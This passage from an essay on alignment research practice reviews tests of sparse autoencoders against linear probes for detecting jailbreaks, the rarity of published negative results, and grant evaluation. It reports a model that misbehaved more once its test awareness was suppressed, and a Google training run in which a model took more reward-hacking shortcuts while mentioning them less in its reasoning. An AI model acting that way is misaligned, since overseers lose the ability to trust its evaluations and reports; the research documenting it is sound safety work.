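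The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder doesn't measure whether a feature means anything. An autoencoder can rebuild activations well with features that match none of the model's own concepts, and nobody has a list of those concepts to check against.

### What the work cost

Gemma Scope is the best-documented part of the investment. It includes more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features, covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models and a few layers of a third. Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. They also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, which Google DeepMind (2024) compared to a million copies of English Wikipedia.

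Staff time probably cost more than computing. Training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. If a chip performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a fifth of that computing would cost about $350,000, excluding storage and earlier experiments. Eight people signed the team's report on its 2025 test. If all eight had worked on sparse autoencoders throughout 2024, at the $500,000 per person per year that Arb Research assumed for AI companies, their time would have cost $4 million. That is probably too high for this team, whose members say the work took up "much of 2024", but many other teams were also working on the method.

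### Google DeepMind's test

The team wanted a task that mattered outside interpretability and might favor sparse autoencoders. It chose detecting harmful requests, including those that use a jailbreak (wording meant to get past a model's safety training). Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in an informal post in March 2025.

The simple alternative was a linear probe. Researchers build one by collecting activations from harmful and harmless requests, then fitting a set of weights, w, and a constant, b, so that the score w · x + b is high when the activation x comes from a harmful request. A probe takes little compute to train and run, but it can detect only what it was trained to detect from labelled examples. The team compared this probe with probes that could use only a few of an autoencoder's features.

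The training set had 4,046 requests. An out-of-distribution set had another 3,850, drawn from different sources and using jailbreaks absent from the training set. Some requests only looked harmful. For example, a training request might ask how many words a dangerous passage contained, while one in the new set might ask for the passage in capital letters. The team expected the linear probe to do better on familiar data, because it could use everything in the activation. The team thought a few meaningful features might do better on new data, because they would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

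The linear probe did better on both. Each score below is the probability that a probe rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One feature | Could not fit even the training examples | Below the linear probe, though the best came close in some cases |
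| About 20 features | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the rebuilt activation | About 0.001 to 0.002 lower than on the original | About 0.04 to 0.05 lower |

Five features closed most of the gap, but some of it remained on new data even with more features. The last row suggests that this was partly because rebuilding the activation removed information that hardly mattered for familiar requests but did matter for new ones. The team also trained the autoencoders further on chat conversations, in case they had seen too few, but this closed only about half of the gap.

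Smith and colleagues could not tell why the features had done worse. "Harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would struggle. The autoencoders might also have learned the right concepts badly, missed some altogether, or learned accidental patterns as readily as real ones. The team suspected a mixture of these explanations, some of which count against the whole approach and others only against the autoencoders of the time.

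It therefore did not think its own test was enough reason to change direction, and was influenced more by how many other teams had looked for a practical advantage and found little. It decided to stop prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders but keep them as a tool, and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

The test also showed that a simple linear probe worked well on jailbreaks it had not been trained on. The team had not expected this, and concluded that developers could already use such probes to monitor models cheaply for unsafe behaviour.

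### Did other tests agree?

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of probes, covering 113 datasets with questions such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether one sentence followed logically from another. The test simulated a researcher who picked whichever of five ordinary methods did best on a validation set. When autoencoder probes were added to the choices, the researcher would have picked one for 14 of the datasets, but average performance on the final test fell slightly. Autoencoder probes also did not help on average when examples were scarce, one class was rare, or many labels were wrong.

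One of their examples shows that a feature can look better than it is. A feature for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 at finding the phrase in English sentences. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. Someone who saw only a label such as "mentions of living rooms" would have missed this limit.

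An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for autoencoders when probes could combine information from a whole prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, autoencoders won on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. That share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes also had a good way to combine information. More than half of the apparent wins had come from a weak baseline, much like the thousandfold advantage that Redwood first reported for its attack tool.

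Steering with sparse autoencoders also went badly. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for detecting 500 concepts and for making two Gemma models write about them. A language model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for mentioning the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was an average that dropped to zero if any of the three was zero.

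| Method | Detecting a concept (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of extra training | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, existing labels | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means is one of the simplest such methods. Researchers average the activations from texts that contain a concept, subtract the average for texts that don't contain it, and use the result as the concept's direction. Wu and colleagues needed only 144 examples per concept, which a language model wrote for less than a cent in total.

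The last two rows of the table suggest that bad labels caused most of the failure at detection. When the researchers chose a feature using their examples instead of its existing label, the autoencoders came close to the best methods at detection, but steering did not improve. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the poor scores were partly due to the automatic labels, which often described particular words and missed broader ideas.

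The three failures are not independent. All three tests used Gemma Scope, so a flaw in it could have affected every result. Two members of DeepMind's team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the study of 113 datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main comparisons with autoencoders that another group had trained on Meta's Llama, so a flaw in Gemma Scope is unlikely to explain the probe results. AxBench did not run a similar check on its steering results.

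### Improving the wrong number

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Smith and seven colleagues explained what they thought they had done wrong. For much of 2024 they had judged autoencoders by how accurate the autoencoders' reconstructions of activations were with a given number of active features, and they found designs that improved this measure. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable but was unrealistic, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would let an autoencoder do.

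The team started this work to find out whether autoencoders could produce a readable version of any activation. It felt it had learned little either way in the first six months after Anthropic's influential early paper of October 2023. It had shown that the method still worked on large models, which was necessary but gave little evidence about whether the method was useful. Lieberum's group had already written in 2024 that there was no consensus on how to measure an autoencoder's quality, so the team knew about the problem while it was running one of the largest projects in the field.

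The team now recommends choosing a proxy task, something researchers can measure today that would show progress towards a larger goal. It also suggests trying the simplest methods first, such as prompts and probes, and developing new ones only if those fail. For more open-ended work, the team tries to limit exploration to about two weeks before looking for a task that could confirm its findings.

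Smith et al. gave an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations linked to this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did not beat it, although researchers had hoped for years that autoencoders would find cleaner directions than such simple methods.

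Proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector might score perfectly by catching models that openly write about lying, yet miss a model that hides its intentions. The team advises researchers to keep asking how success on the proxy task could differ from success at the real goal. Reconstruction error was also a proxy, for usefulness, and the team had gone too long without checking whether the two were connected.

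### Bad features or bad measurements?

Studies in 2026 have strengthened the case against sparse autoencoders in some ways and weakened it in others. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial activations, so that they knew the true features. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 features, some much more common than others, as they seem to be in real models. Each design accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, recovered 43%. All four mostly found the common features and missed the rare ones.

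That is a serious problem for anyone hoping to find signs of deception, which may be rare. It also confirms that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without finding the right concepts. But the large difference between designs makes it harder to dismiss the whole approach. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three designs, including the one Gemma Scope used, recovered almost none.

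The same researchers then trained autoencoders on real models while keeping some parts at or near their random starting values. The best version scored about as well as normally trained autoencoders: 0.87 versus 0.90 for how easy its features were to interpret, 0.69 versus 0.72 on a probing task, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on a test of whether changing features could edit particular facts. If partly random autoencoders do this well, a good score on these tests is weak evidence that normal training has found a model's real concepts.

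The directions in the most successful version were only partly random. Each could turn up to about 37 degrees from its starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning. Versions with completely fixed directions did worse, scoring between 0.57 and 0.62 on fact editing, for example, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 after normal training. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

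The evaluations seem poor. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six measures from the field's standard set. On two, scores could fall as an autoencoder received more training, which would imply that an untrained one was better. He also compared four versions of a single design, training each three times from different random starting points. Only seven of 34 scores differed reliably between the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction, so researchers who picked the best version from a single run would often have been choosing by luck.

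The most reliable measure of usefulness that Chanin tested was based on the 113 datasets from Kantamneni's group. The group set out to learn whether autoencoders were useful, and its work also gave supporters of autoencoders a better way to improve them. Measurement problems remain, though. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) examines how unusually large activations distort the results for several published sets of autoencoders, including newer ones for Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

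*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) also seriously challenges the AxBench result on steering. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with the tags that people attach to their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, on subjects from cooking to physics. For each forum, they matched features to tags, removed features that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, although prompting was still better.

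This shows that some features can steer a model well and that AxBench underestimated them, but not that autoencoders match LoRA. The LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts, while the new scores came from tags that were often simpler. Prompting also scored higher with the new tags, so LoRA might have as well. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the best matches from a very large set of features, so a developer who needs to control one particular behaviour may find no suitable feature. They see steering mainly as a research tool, because it works by "controlled damage" to the model.

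### Finding what nobody was looking for

Probes and difference in means only work if a researcher already knows which concept to look for. An autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody had thought of, and this use has held up best. Smith and colleagues list several discoveries: some models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, some plan ahead without writing the plan down, and researchers have used autoencoders to uncover a hidden goal that others had deliberately trained into a model.

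Autoencoders are also good at exposing faulty data. During DeepMind's test, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. The harmful examples were all instructions, while the harmless ones included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before its final comparison. This gave the linear probe a somewhat unfair advantage, because it benefited from data cleaned using the autoencoders.

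Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults. In a dataset of human and AI writing, the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop. In a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one feature repeatedly failed to match the labels, often because the labels were wrong. Three language models then classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority label differed from the official one in 25% of cases.

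The researchers later found the same faults with ordinary probes by looking at the highest-scoring texts. Compared with probes, the autoencoders mostly saved time here, because public websites already listed and labelled their features. An ordinary probe also gives only one direction to examine, so it might miss a fault that is only the second or third strongest pattern in the data.

In December 2025, nine months after its team lowered the priority of research on sparse autoencoders, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, which covers every size of Gemma 3. The project stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the original Gemma Scope. This is a large further investment in a method that the company's own researchers no longer expect to transform the field. It will be easier to justify if outside researchers use the release to explain behaviour in these models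 that they could not have explained with fewer resources.

### Is task performance a fair test?

One reader objected that even a perfect autoencoder might have lost to the ordinary methods on the 113 datasets. A probe learns the distinction that its examples define, while an autoencoder is supposed to find the model's own concepts. Those may not include whether a headline appeared on the front page, so an autoencoder could find all of them and still be a poor way to sort headlines.

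DeepMind's team partly agreed. After its test, it was much less sure that even the best possible autoencoder should beat a linear probe on new data. That doubt makes the result considerably weaker evidence against autoencoders. In the earlier Bayesian example, failing a test that a sound idea would pass 80% of the time lowered the idea's chance of being right from 30% to about 8%. If an autoencoder that had found a model's real concepts would beat the probe only 40% of the time, losing would lower that chance from 30% to only about 21%.

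The result is much more informative about whether autoencoders are practical detectors. Developers who want to catch harmful requests need a good detector, whether or not it uses the model's own concepts. The linear probe was better at this and used less compute.

Another critic worries that judging methods by task scores will discourage attempts to understand models. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, and a simple prompt will often score better on any particular task. If funders support only the methods that score best, researchers may stop asking how models work. Fully reverse-engineering a large model was also always very ambitious, and a few years of limited progress may not be enough to judge that goal.

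DeepMind's team replies that a task can test understanding directly. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to discover it. Another test is whether a team that claims to understand a behaviour can predict which small change to a prompt would stop it. These tests suit autoencoders better than detecting a known concept does, because the researchers do not know in advance what they will find. But they are harder to run many times, so the results may depend on a few memorable cases.

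The disappointment with sparse autoencoders has gone too far, according to agarriga. He accepts that they still explain only about 80% of the variation in activations, but considers them the best attempt so far to find the concepts that language models use. Researchers can account for some of the missing 20% by treating the reconstruction error as a separate part of the model. If the error matters a great deal for some behaviour, they know the features have not explained it. This makes an imperfect autoencoder safer to use, though it does not supply the missing concepts.

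### What could researchers have learned earlier?

The comparison with linear probes did not need hundreds of autoencoders. DeepMind's main test used one layer of one model. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their autoencoders in about 12 hours on a single processor, which would cost about $24 at $2 an hour. Most of the expense would have been people's time. Three researchers working on a test for three months in early 2024, at $500,000 a year each, would have cost about $375,000.

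Whether the test would have been worth its cost depends on what the team would have done with the result. Suppose it had led four of the team's eight members to move to other work a year earlier, redirecting $2 million of their time. If that work was worth 20% more than what they were doing, the gain would be $400,000, barely more than the cost of the test. The potential gain across the field was much larger, because many other groups were developing autoencoders and could have used the same result.

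Testing the first sparse autoencoder designs would probably have given much the same answer as testing later ones. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer ones seemed slightly better for probing, but the trend was too small to distinguish from chance. Nobody could have been sure of this in early 2024, when supporters could reasonably have argued that the autoencoders were still too primitive for a fair test.

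The mistake looks more obvious now than it did beforehand. DeepMind's team expected its features to do well on new data and was surprised when they did not. A test is more valuable when people are unsure of the result, and the reason for running one was already clear. In August 2024, the month the Gemma Scope paper appeared, another interpretability researcher publicly called the field's rapid agreement on autoencoders premature because autoencoders had no record of practical success.

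Gemma Scope made later criticism much easier. AxBench, the study of 113 datasets and the reply to AxBench all relied on it, and most academic groups could not have afforded to train so many autoencoders on models of that size. But these studies used only a handful of layers, so a much smaller release would have been enough for them. The full set was meant for tracing how a model's computations develop from layer to layer, and whether it was worth the extra cost depends mainly on what researchers learn from such tracing.

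Other lessons required better models. Nobody could have tested ways to suppress Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested before a model showed such awareness strongly enough to spoil an evaluation. Hidden planning and deliberate deception are also easier to study in models capable of them. An early test could have shown that autoencoders detect known concepts poorly, but it would have revealed much less about how well they find unknown ones.

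## What does publishing a failure add, and why is it rare?

An early test of sparse autoencoders could have helped many labs, but only if they had heard about the result. Researchers often leave their failures unpublished. This wastes money because other teams repeat the failed work, and because readers who see only the successes overestimate how well a method works.

Suppose five teams plan to try the same alignment approach one after another, at $2 million each, and the approach doesn't work. Each team would run the good test from the earlier Bayesian example, which succeeds 80% of the time if an approach works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. If the first team fails and publishes, a reader who gave the approach a 30% chance of working should lower that to about 8%. If the result persuades the other four teams not to try, they save $8 million.

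If nobody publishes failures, all five teams go ahead, and there is a 23% chance that at least one of them gets a positive result by luck. Suppose exactly one does and publishes it. A reader who sees only that paper should raise their estimate of the chance that the approach works from 30% to 87%, while a reader who saw all five results would put it at about 1%. The lucky team was honest, but a sixth team may spend another $2 million because of its paper.

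### How many failures go missing

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal called this the "file drawer problem" in 1979. In the extreme case he described, journals contain only the 5% of studies that succeed by chance, while the other 95% sit in file drawers. Researchers can't easily find out how close a real field comes to this, because unpublished studies leave few traces.

In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014), Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits got around the problem by starting with a complete list of studies. The list came from TESS, an American program that runs survey experiments for researchers who win its grant competition. Experts review every proposal, and TESS requires samples large enough to detect an effect, so bad design probably doesn't explain why a study disappears. Franco and colleagues followed 221 of these experiments from 2002 to 2012, and emailed the researchers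 behind more than 100 studies that had left no trace.

About 60% of the studies with strong results appeared in print, compared with 20% of those with null results, in which most or all hypotheses lacked statistical support. Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results. Among the studies they did write up, the strength of the results made no significant difference to the chance of publication.

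Most of the loss therefore happened before any editor saw a paper. Of 26 researchers who explained why they had not written up a null result, 15 thought nobody would publish it, even if they found it interesting themselves. Nine had moved on to other projects. Two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses with smaller, less representative samples, and left the better evidence against those hypotheses unpublished.

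Journals may still be partly to blame, despite these findings. Many of the researchers were responding to what they believed editors wanted. They may also have written up only their most interesting null results, and editors might have rejected the rest more often.

#### Accepting a paper before the results exist

A registered report removes much of this uncertainty. Researchers submit their question and methods, and the journal decides whether to accept the paper before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

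Missing papers probably explain only part of that gap. If 44 of every 100 studies succeed, and researchers publish successes and failures at the rates Franco and colleagues found, about 70% of published results would be positive. To reach 96%, journals would have to publish all 44 successes and fewer than two of the 56 failures. Researchers may also try several analyses until one gives a positive result, which a registered report makes much harder. Some may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, but it clearly gives readers reason to doubt a 96% success rate.

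Registered reports would suit large alignment tests with a clear question, such as whether sparse autoencoders beat linear probes on new data. Reviewers could object to the comparison before a team spent months on it. The format suits exploratory work less well, because researchers often change their question as they learn more.

### Negative results in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers usually have to show that a new method beats the best existing ones on a standard test. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, argued that this discourages unusual ideas and leads teams to repeat one another's failures. By 2023, researchers were publishing more than 4,000 AI papers a month, so many failures could be repeated, although the paper does not estimate how many are.

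Karl and colleagues distinguish new methods that fail to beat existing ones from established methods that do worse than people expected. Papers of the second kind are easier to publish, and some have been very influential. In 1994, for example, researchers explained why the networks then used for text and other sequences had trouble learning how distant parts of a sequence were related. Three years later, other researchers designed a network to avoid this problem. Redwood's classifier belongs to the first kind, and the tests of sparse autoencoders belong to the second.

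A common objection is that a method may fail because of a bug or badly chosen settings. Karl and colleagues reply that a method can also succeed because of lucky settings or carefully selected data. This is true, but one sound success shows that a method can work, while one failure may show only that a particular version didn't. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) acknowledges that a convincing negative result often needs stronger controls than a small improvement does.

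*A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) shows why those controls matter. The researchers tested a detector for faked videos with extra components for analysing image frequencies. The detector at first seemed worse than a simpler version, but this deficit disappeared when they changed how they trained it. When they trained both versions the same way, the extra components brought no detectable gain. If they had published their first result, they would have reported a failure that was mostly due to the training.

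#### Attempts to change what conferences accept

The most ambitious of Karl and colleagues' eight proposals is for reviewers to judge a paper's idea and experimental design first, from a version without results, much as they would for a registered report. A simpler one is to encourage researchers to briefly describe what they tried without success, even in a paper about something that worked. Winners of research competitions could do this especially easily, because organisers often guarantee to publish their papers.

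Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proposed a related change in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. Conferences are the main place to publish in machine learning, but most have no way to attach a correction to an accepted paper. In one case, a new training method seemed to beat the standard one because its developers had tuned the latter badly. The researcher who found the error explained it only on Twitter because they believed the field would not value a paper about it.

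The new track would accept researchers' critiques of their own work and of other people's. Reviewers would judge whether a critique was rigorous and important, and the original researchers could respond. That safeguard matters because refutations can be wrong too. One team said it had broken a defence against adversarial attacks, then found errors in its experiments and had to revise its claims.

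Neither proposal has made publishing negative results normal. The paper on faked videos, from August 2026, still describes them as "structurally under-published". Researchers can submit them to specialised workshops, such as "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!", but by 2024 an online journal for negative results had been mostly inactive for several years. Publication also doesn't guarantee readers. Schaeffer and colleagues point to a peer-reviewed critique that had 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

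#### More papers and less room

Most machine-learning researchers post their papers on arXiv, a free website, before or instead of publishing them elsewhere. In October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions per month, which made it slightly harder to share minor results. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its procedures. The site received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, partly because AI tools speed up research.

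According to Wen Le (闻乐, 2026), arXiv was particularly concerned about "thin papers", which have little content, and "salami papers", which split one piece of work into several. A moderator could easily mistake a small negative result for a thin paper. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the submission limit, points out that rejected submissions count towards it, so a researcher with two stronger papers ready may not risk using a submission on a minor failure.

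The limit will probably have little effect on people who write a few papers a year. It also applies only to whoever submits the paper, as the blogger telescoper (2026) noted, so members of a team can take turns. It matters more to small groups that use AI to run many experiments, but they could combine several related failures in one paper, which would often be more useful to readers.

AI may also make records of failure more valuable, because an agent can read thousands of them before choosing an experiment. In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026), researchers gave an agent three wave-simulation problems. It solved none without records of earlier work, one with records of successes, and all three with records of failures. In one case, the failure records ruled out two approaches and led the agent to change only one part of its previous attempt, and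 the revised version worked.

Three problems are too few to show how large the benefit is, and methods usually fail for clearer reasons in a wave simulation than in alignment research. Still, keeping records of failures is getting easier. Anthropic's automated researchers tried 1,601 methods in one study, and a program could log every failure along with its settings and score.

### How Makani documented its failure

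Makani, an energy company owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent 13 years trying to generate electricity with kites. It gave outsiders far more than a short account of what went wrong. Echeverri, who worked on the project for most of those years, wrote about it in *Sharing Makani with the world* (2020).

Makani wanted to replace the massive steel tower of a conventional wind turbine with a lightweight flying machine on a tether, so that people could use winds that were otherwise too expensive or impractical to reach. The kite flew in loops and sent electricity down the tether. The final version flew autonomously from a floating platform anchored in deep water. It made the world's first offshore flight of an airborne wind turbine off the Norwegian coast in 2019.

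By then ordinary wind power had become one of the cheapest sources of electricity. Makani's route to a commercial product was longer and riskier than the team had hoped, and the company closed in 2020 because it could not find the investment to continue. The kite had flown and generated power, so this was more a commercial failure than a negative result about the technology. The closure is weak evidence about whether a cheaper design could have competed.

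In September 2020 the Makani team released a three-part technical report, its code, flight logs and technical videos. It also promised not to enforce its patents anywhere in the world. *The Makani Collection*, a page from X, the Alphabet laboratory that housed the project, lists a separate simulation tool and an Internet Archive copy of all the material.

Together these materials are much more useful than a report alone. The flight logs let engineers check the report's explanations and compare simulated flights with real ones, and the code gives them working software to start from. The patent promise matters just as much to a company, which could otherwise be sued for building the kite. The outside copy protects the collection if Alphabet stops maintaining it.

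Echeverri expected the material to interest other airborne wind developers, aerospace experts and students. The collection shows what Makani released but not who has used it, so its benefits are still uncertain. A reviewer could look for new versions of the code, research based on the flight logs, and companies that rely on the patent promise. Downloads would be weaker evidence, because many people might read the report out of curiosity.

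Makani also had advantages that few alignment teams share. It was leaving the business, so it had little reason to fear competitors, and its owner could afford to release the patents. But an alignment team could publish its code, trained models, test results and reasons for important choices, which would be the equivalent of most of this collection. It would be best to assemble these before people leave. Echeverri had already moved to a robotics project by the time she wrote about Makani.

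### Google's warning about training on reasoning

Google published an unwelcome result from a much smaller project. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of bad behaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. If training also scores the written reasoning, a model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them.

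That seems to have happened in a small training run that Google analysed to estimate the effect of such training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the run in a short passage, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

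A rough calculation shows how this could mislead a developer. Suppose the 26% rise was a rise in shortcuts, from 100 at the start to 126 at the end. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and about 80 of the later 126. A developer who read only the reasoning would think the problem had shrunk slightly, although it had grown by about a quarter.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This makes it much more likely that training on the reasoning caused the change. The evidence still comes from one small run, and another model might respond differently.

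The disclosure is valuable because other companies may be tempted to train on a model's reasoning, and Google gave them numbers to compare with their own. The analysis probably cost little, since Google used an existing run. But the result was also easy to admit, because the run was not part of any production model. Publishing a similar problem in a model that customers were using would be stronger evidence of a company's openness.

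### Choosing how much to publish

Researchers have several good reasons not to publish everything, but few of them justify saying nothing. The table lists the main reasons and a suitable form of publication for each.

| Reason for silence | Form that would help | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Writing takes too long | A short note, or a section on failed attempts in another paper | Readers may lack the detail to judge the test |
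| A failure could harm someone's career | A registered report | Review delays the experiment |
| Competitors could benefit | Results without the code or data; a full release after the company leaves the field | Outsiders can't check the work, or have to wait |
| Others could misuse the result | A private warning to affected developers, then a public account without the method | Fewer people can learn from the details |

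#### Writing time and reputation

At Arb Research's figure of $500,000 per person per year, a note that takes one researcher a week costs about $10,000, and a full paper that takes two months costs about $83,000. If publishing might stop another team from wasting $2 million, the note needs a 0.5% chance of doing so to justify its cost, and the paper needs about a 4% chance. The paper is more convincing, but it would have to be almost nine times as likely to stop the other team to be as cost-effective as the note.

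Many failures aren't worth even a week of writing up. If everyone in the field expected a method to fail, a note about it would only give them more to read. Karl and colleagues suggest that a negative result about a new method should be surprising and come with an attempt to explain it. A team could start with a note and write a full paper only if other researchers said they had been planning something similar.

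Reputation is harder to deal with, because the people who benefit from a published failure are usually not the ones it embarrasses. Students and junior researchers have the most to lose, since they may need successful papers to get their next job. Registered reports help them because a journal commits to publishing the study before the result is known. Established teams can take more risk, as Redwood did when it corrected its own overly positive announcement. Funders could help by paying for the write-up or making it a condition of the grant. Franco and colleagues suggested going further and penalising researchers who never write up funded studies.

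#### Commercial secrecy and dangerous results

A company may benefit if its competitors waste money on an approach it has already abandoned. Karl and colleagues describe a game-theory study that found competing researchers and society can both gain from sharing negative results, as long as competition isn't too fierce. If the first to succeed gets the whole reward, as in a race for a patent, each researcher has more reason to withhold negative results.

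Leading AI companies compete fiercely, but competition gives them less reason to withhold some alignment results than others. A company that finds a cheaper way to train models could lose an advantage by publishing it. Publishing a warning that a certain kind of training teaches models to hide their shortcuts reveals much less, and the company also benefits if its competitors' models are safer. Google could publish its figures without revealing how to build Gemini, but outsiders have to trust figures they cannot reproduce.

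Dangerous results, which were MIRI's main worry, call for more care. Publishing a failure is usually less dangerous than publishing a success, because the method didn't work. But it can still point other researchers towards a better approach, and a detailed account of how a safety filter failed could help someone get past it.

Computer-security researchers often handle this by telling the affected company first and publishing after it has fixed the problem. Alignment researchers can do the same when a failure involves a specific product. This works less well for a flaw that nobody knows how to fix, or for a theory whose risks may not become clear for years. In those cases, a team could seek a confidential review or publish a short account without the method, as MIRI could have. Other teams would at least know that someone had tried the approach, and whom to ask before they tried it themselves.

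## How do funders review past alignment grants, and how could they do it better?

After reading about a team's failure, a funder still has to decide whether the grant was a good one, and few AI safety funders have published these judgments. EA Funds is a group of charitable funds that supports AI safety among other causes. In 2022, a critic found that it had made hundreds of grants from about $50 million in donations without publishing any assessment of how they turned out.

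### An outsider's review of 23 grants

The Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, mostly gave small grants to individual researchers and new projects, including work on AI safety. In 2021 an outside researcher, Nuño Sempere, reviewed two rounds of its grants that were at least two years old in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. He searched Google and two online forums for each grantee and judged the project against its stated purpose. He kept the searches short, hoping to get most of the value of a full review in a fraction of the time.

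| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 (22%) |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 (18%) |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 (10%) |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 (13%) |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 (36%) |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere could find almost nothing about the projects that received 36% of the money. The share of money that went to projects that did at least as well as expected could therefore be anywhere from 41%, if these projects all failed, to 76%, if they all succeeded. At first he took the lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he learned that the grantees had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

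His categories are also a poor measure of how much good a project did. One of the successes was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. But Sempere pointed out that the value of the grant depends on whether the videos lead people to become researchers or donors, which he could not measure. This is a serious gap for a hits-based funder, because one enormous success could matter more than the other 22 grants combined.

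In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), Sempere later estimated that his review contained two significant mistakes and about half a dozen minor ones. If each affected a different grant, about a third of his grant evaluations contained a mistake. That is a high error rate for judgments that could damage careers, and it supports his decision to keep the grant-by-grant version private. He worried that a negative public review would hurt researchers who had taken reasonable risks, especially if the review was wrong. He showed the private version to some of the fund's managers, and some of them found it at least somewhat useful.

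### Is careful evaluation possible?

The fund later commissioned reviews of its own. One of its managers wrote that the fund was unhappy with the results and looking for a better approach, but did not explain what was wrong with them.

That comment came during an argument about a $100,000 grant for a video game meant to explain why it is hard to build an AI system that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, a critic could find no trace of the game. Oliver Habryka, the grant's main evaluator, agreed that it looked bad in retrospect, but said most early-stage ventures end this way. He also told donors not to expect analysis like that of GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. He argued that global health has established methods and a long record of results, and that nobody can offer that level of rigour for work on the long-term future.

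Habryka is right that nobody can calculate how many lives an alignment grant has saved, but a reviewer can find out whether a grantee made the game, how many months they worked on it and whether anyone played it. The small size of the grants is a better excuse for not reviewing them thoroughly. The fund's average grant was about $40,000, compared with more than $5 million at GiveWell, so a thorough review could easily have cost more than the grant.

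In 2026 the fund's managers announced in *Closing the LTFF* that they were stepping back and shutting it down. EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has new staff and which EA Funds says will be "tolerant of failure". Giving What We Can, a donor-advice charity, evaluated the old fund in 2023 but says in *Effective Altruism Funds* that it cannot apply its conclusions to the new one, which it will probably evaluate in early 2027. The old fund's managers left much of what they knew about their grants unpublished, and that knowledge will be harder to collect now that they have moved on.

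### How well do funders predict their own grants?

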